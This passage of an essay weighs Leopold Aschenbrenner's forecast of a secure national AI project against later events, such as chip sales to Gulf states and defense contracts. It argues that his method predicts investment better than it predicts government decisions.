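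Federal policy has mostly not followed Aschenbrenner. He thought it reckless to build the most important data centers in Gulf monarchies. Dubach notes, however, that in November 2025 the Trump administration authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A government that regarded AI as the next atomic bomb would hardly have approved those sales. The coalition of democracies that Aschenbrenner wanted has not formed either. The weak version of his forecast has held up better, since defense contracts have expanded and Claude became the first AI model authorized for classified networks.

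His window for the secure project runs to the end of 2028. He also expects events to move as fast as they did in early 2020. If he is right, a quiet December 2026 is only weak evidence against him. The evidence will be stronger if 2027 ends without a serious proposal for a national project. Secrecy could not easily explain such a delay, because Anthropic's shares trade publicly and Congress would have to vote on the money.

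Aschenbrenner's success in predicting investment should only slightly raise confidence in his predictions about government. Dubach found Aschenbrenner's method more convincing for computing and energy than for politics. Spending on data centers had been growing for years, and many companies expected to profit by continuing it. But a takeover would depend on a few decisions by a president and Congress, and there is no trend from which to predict them.
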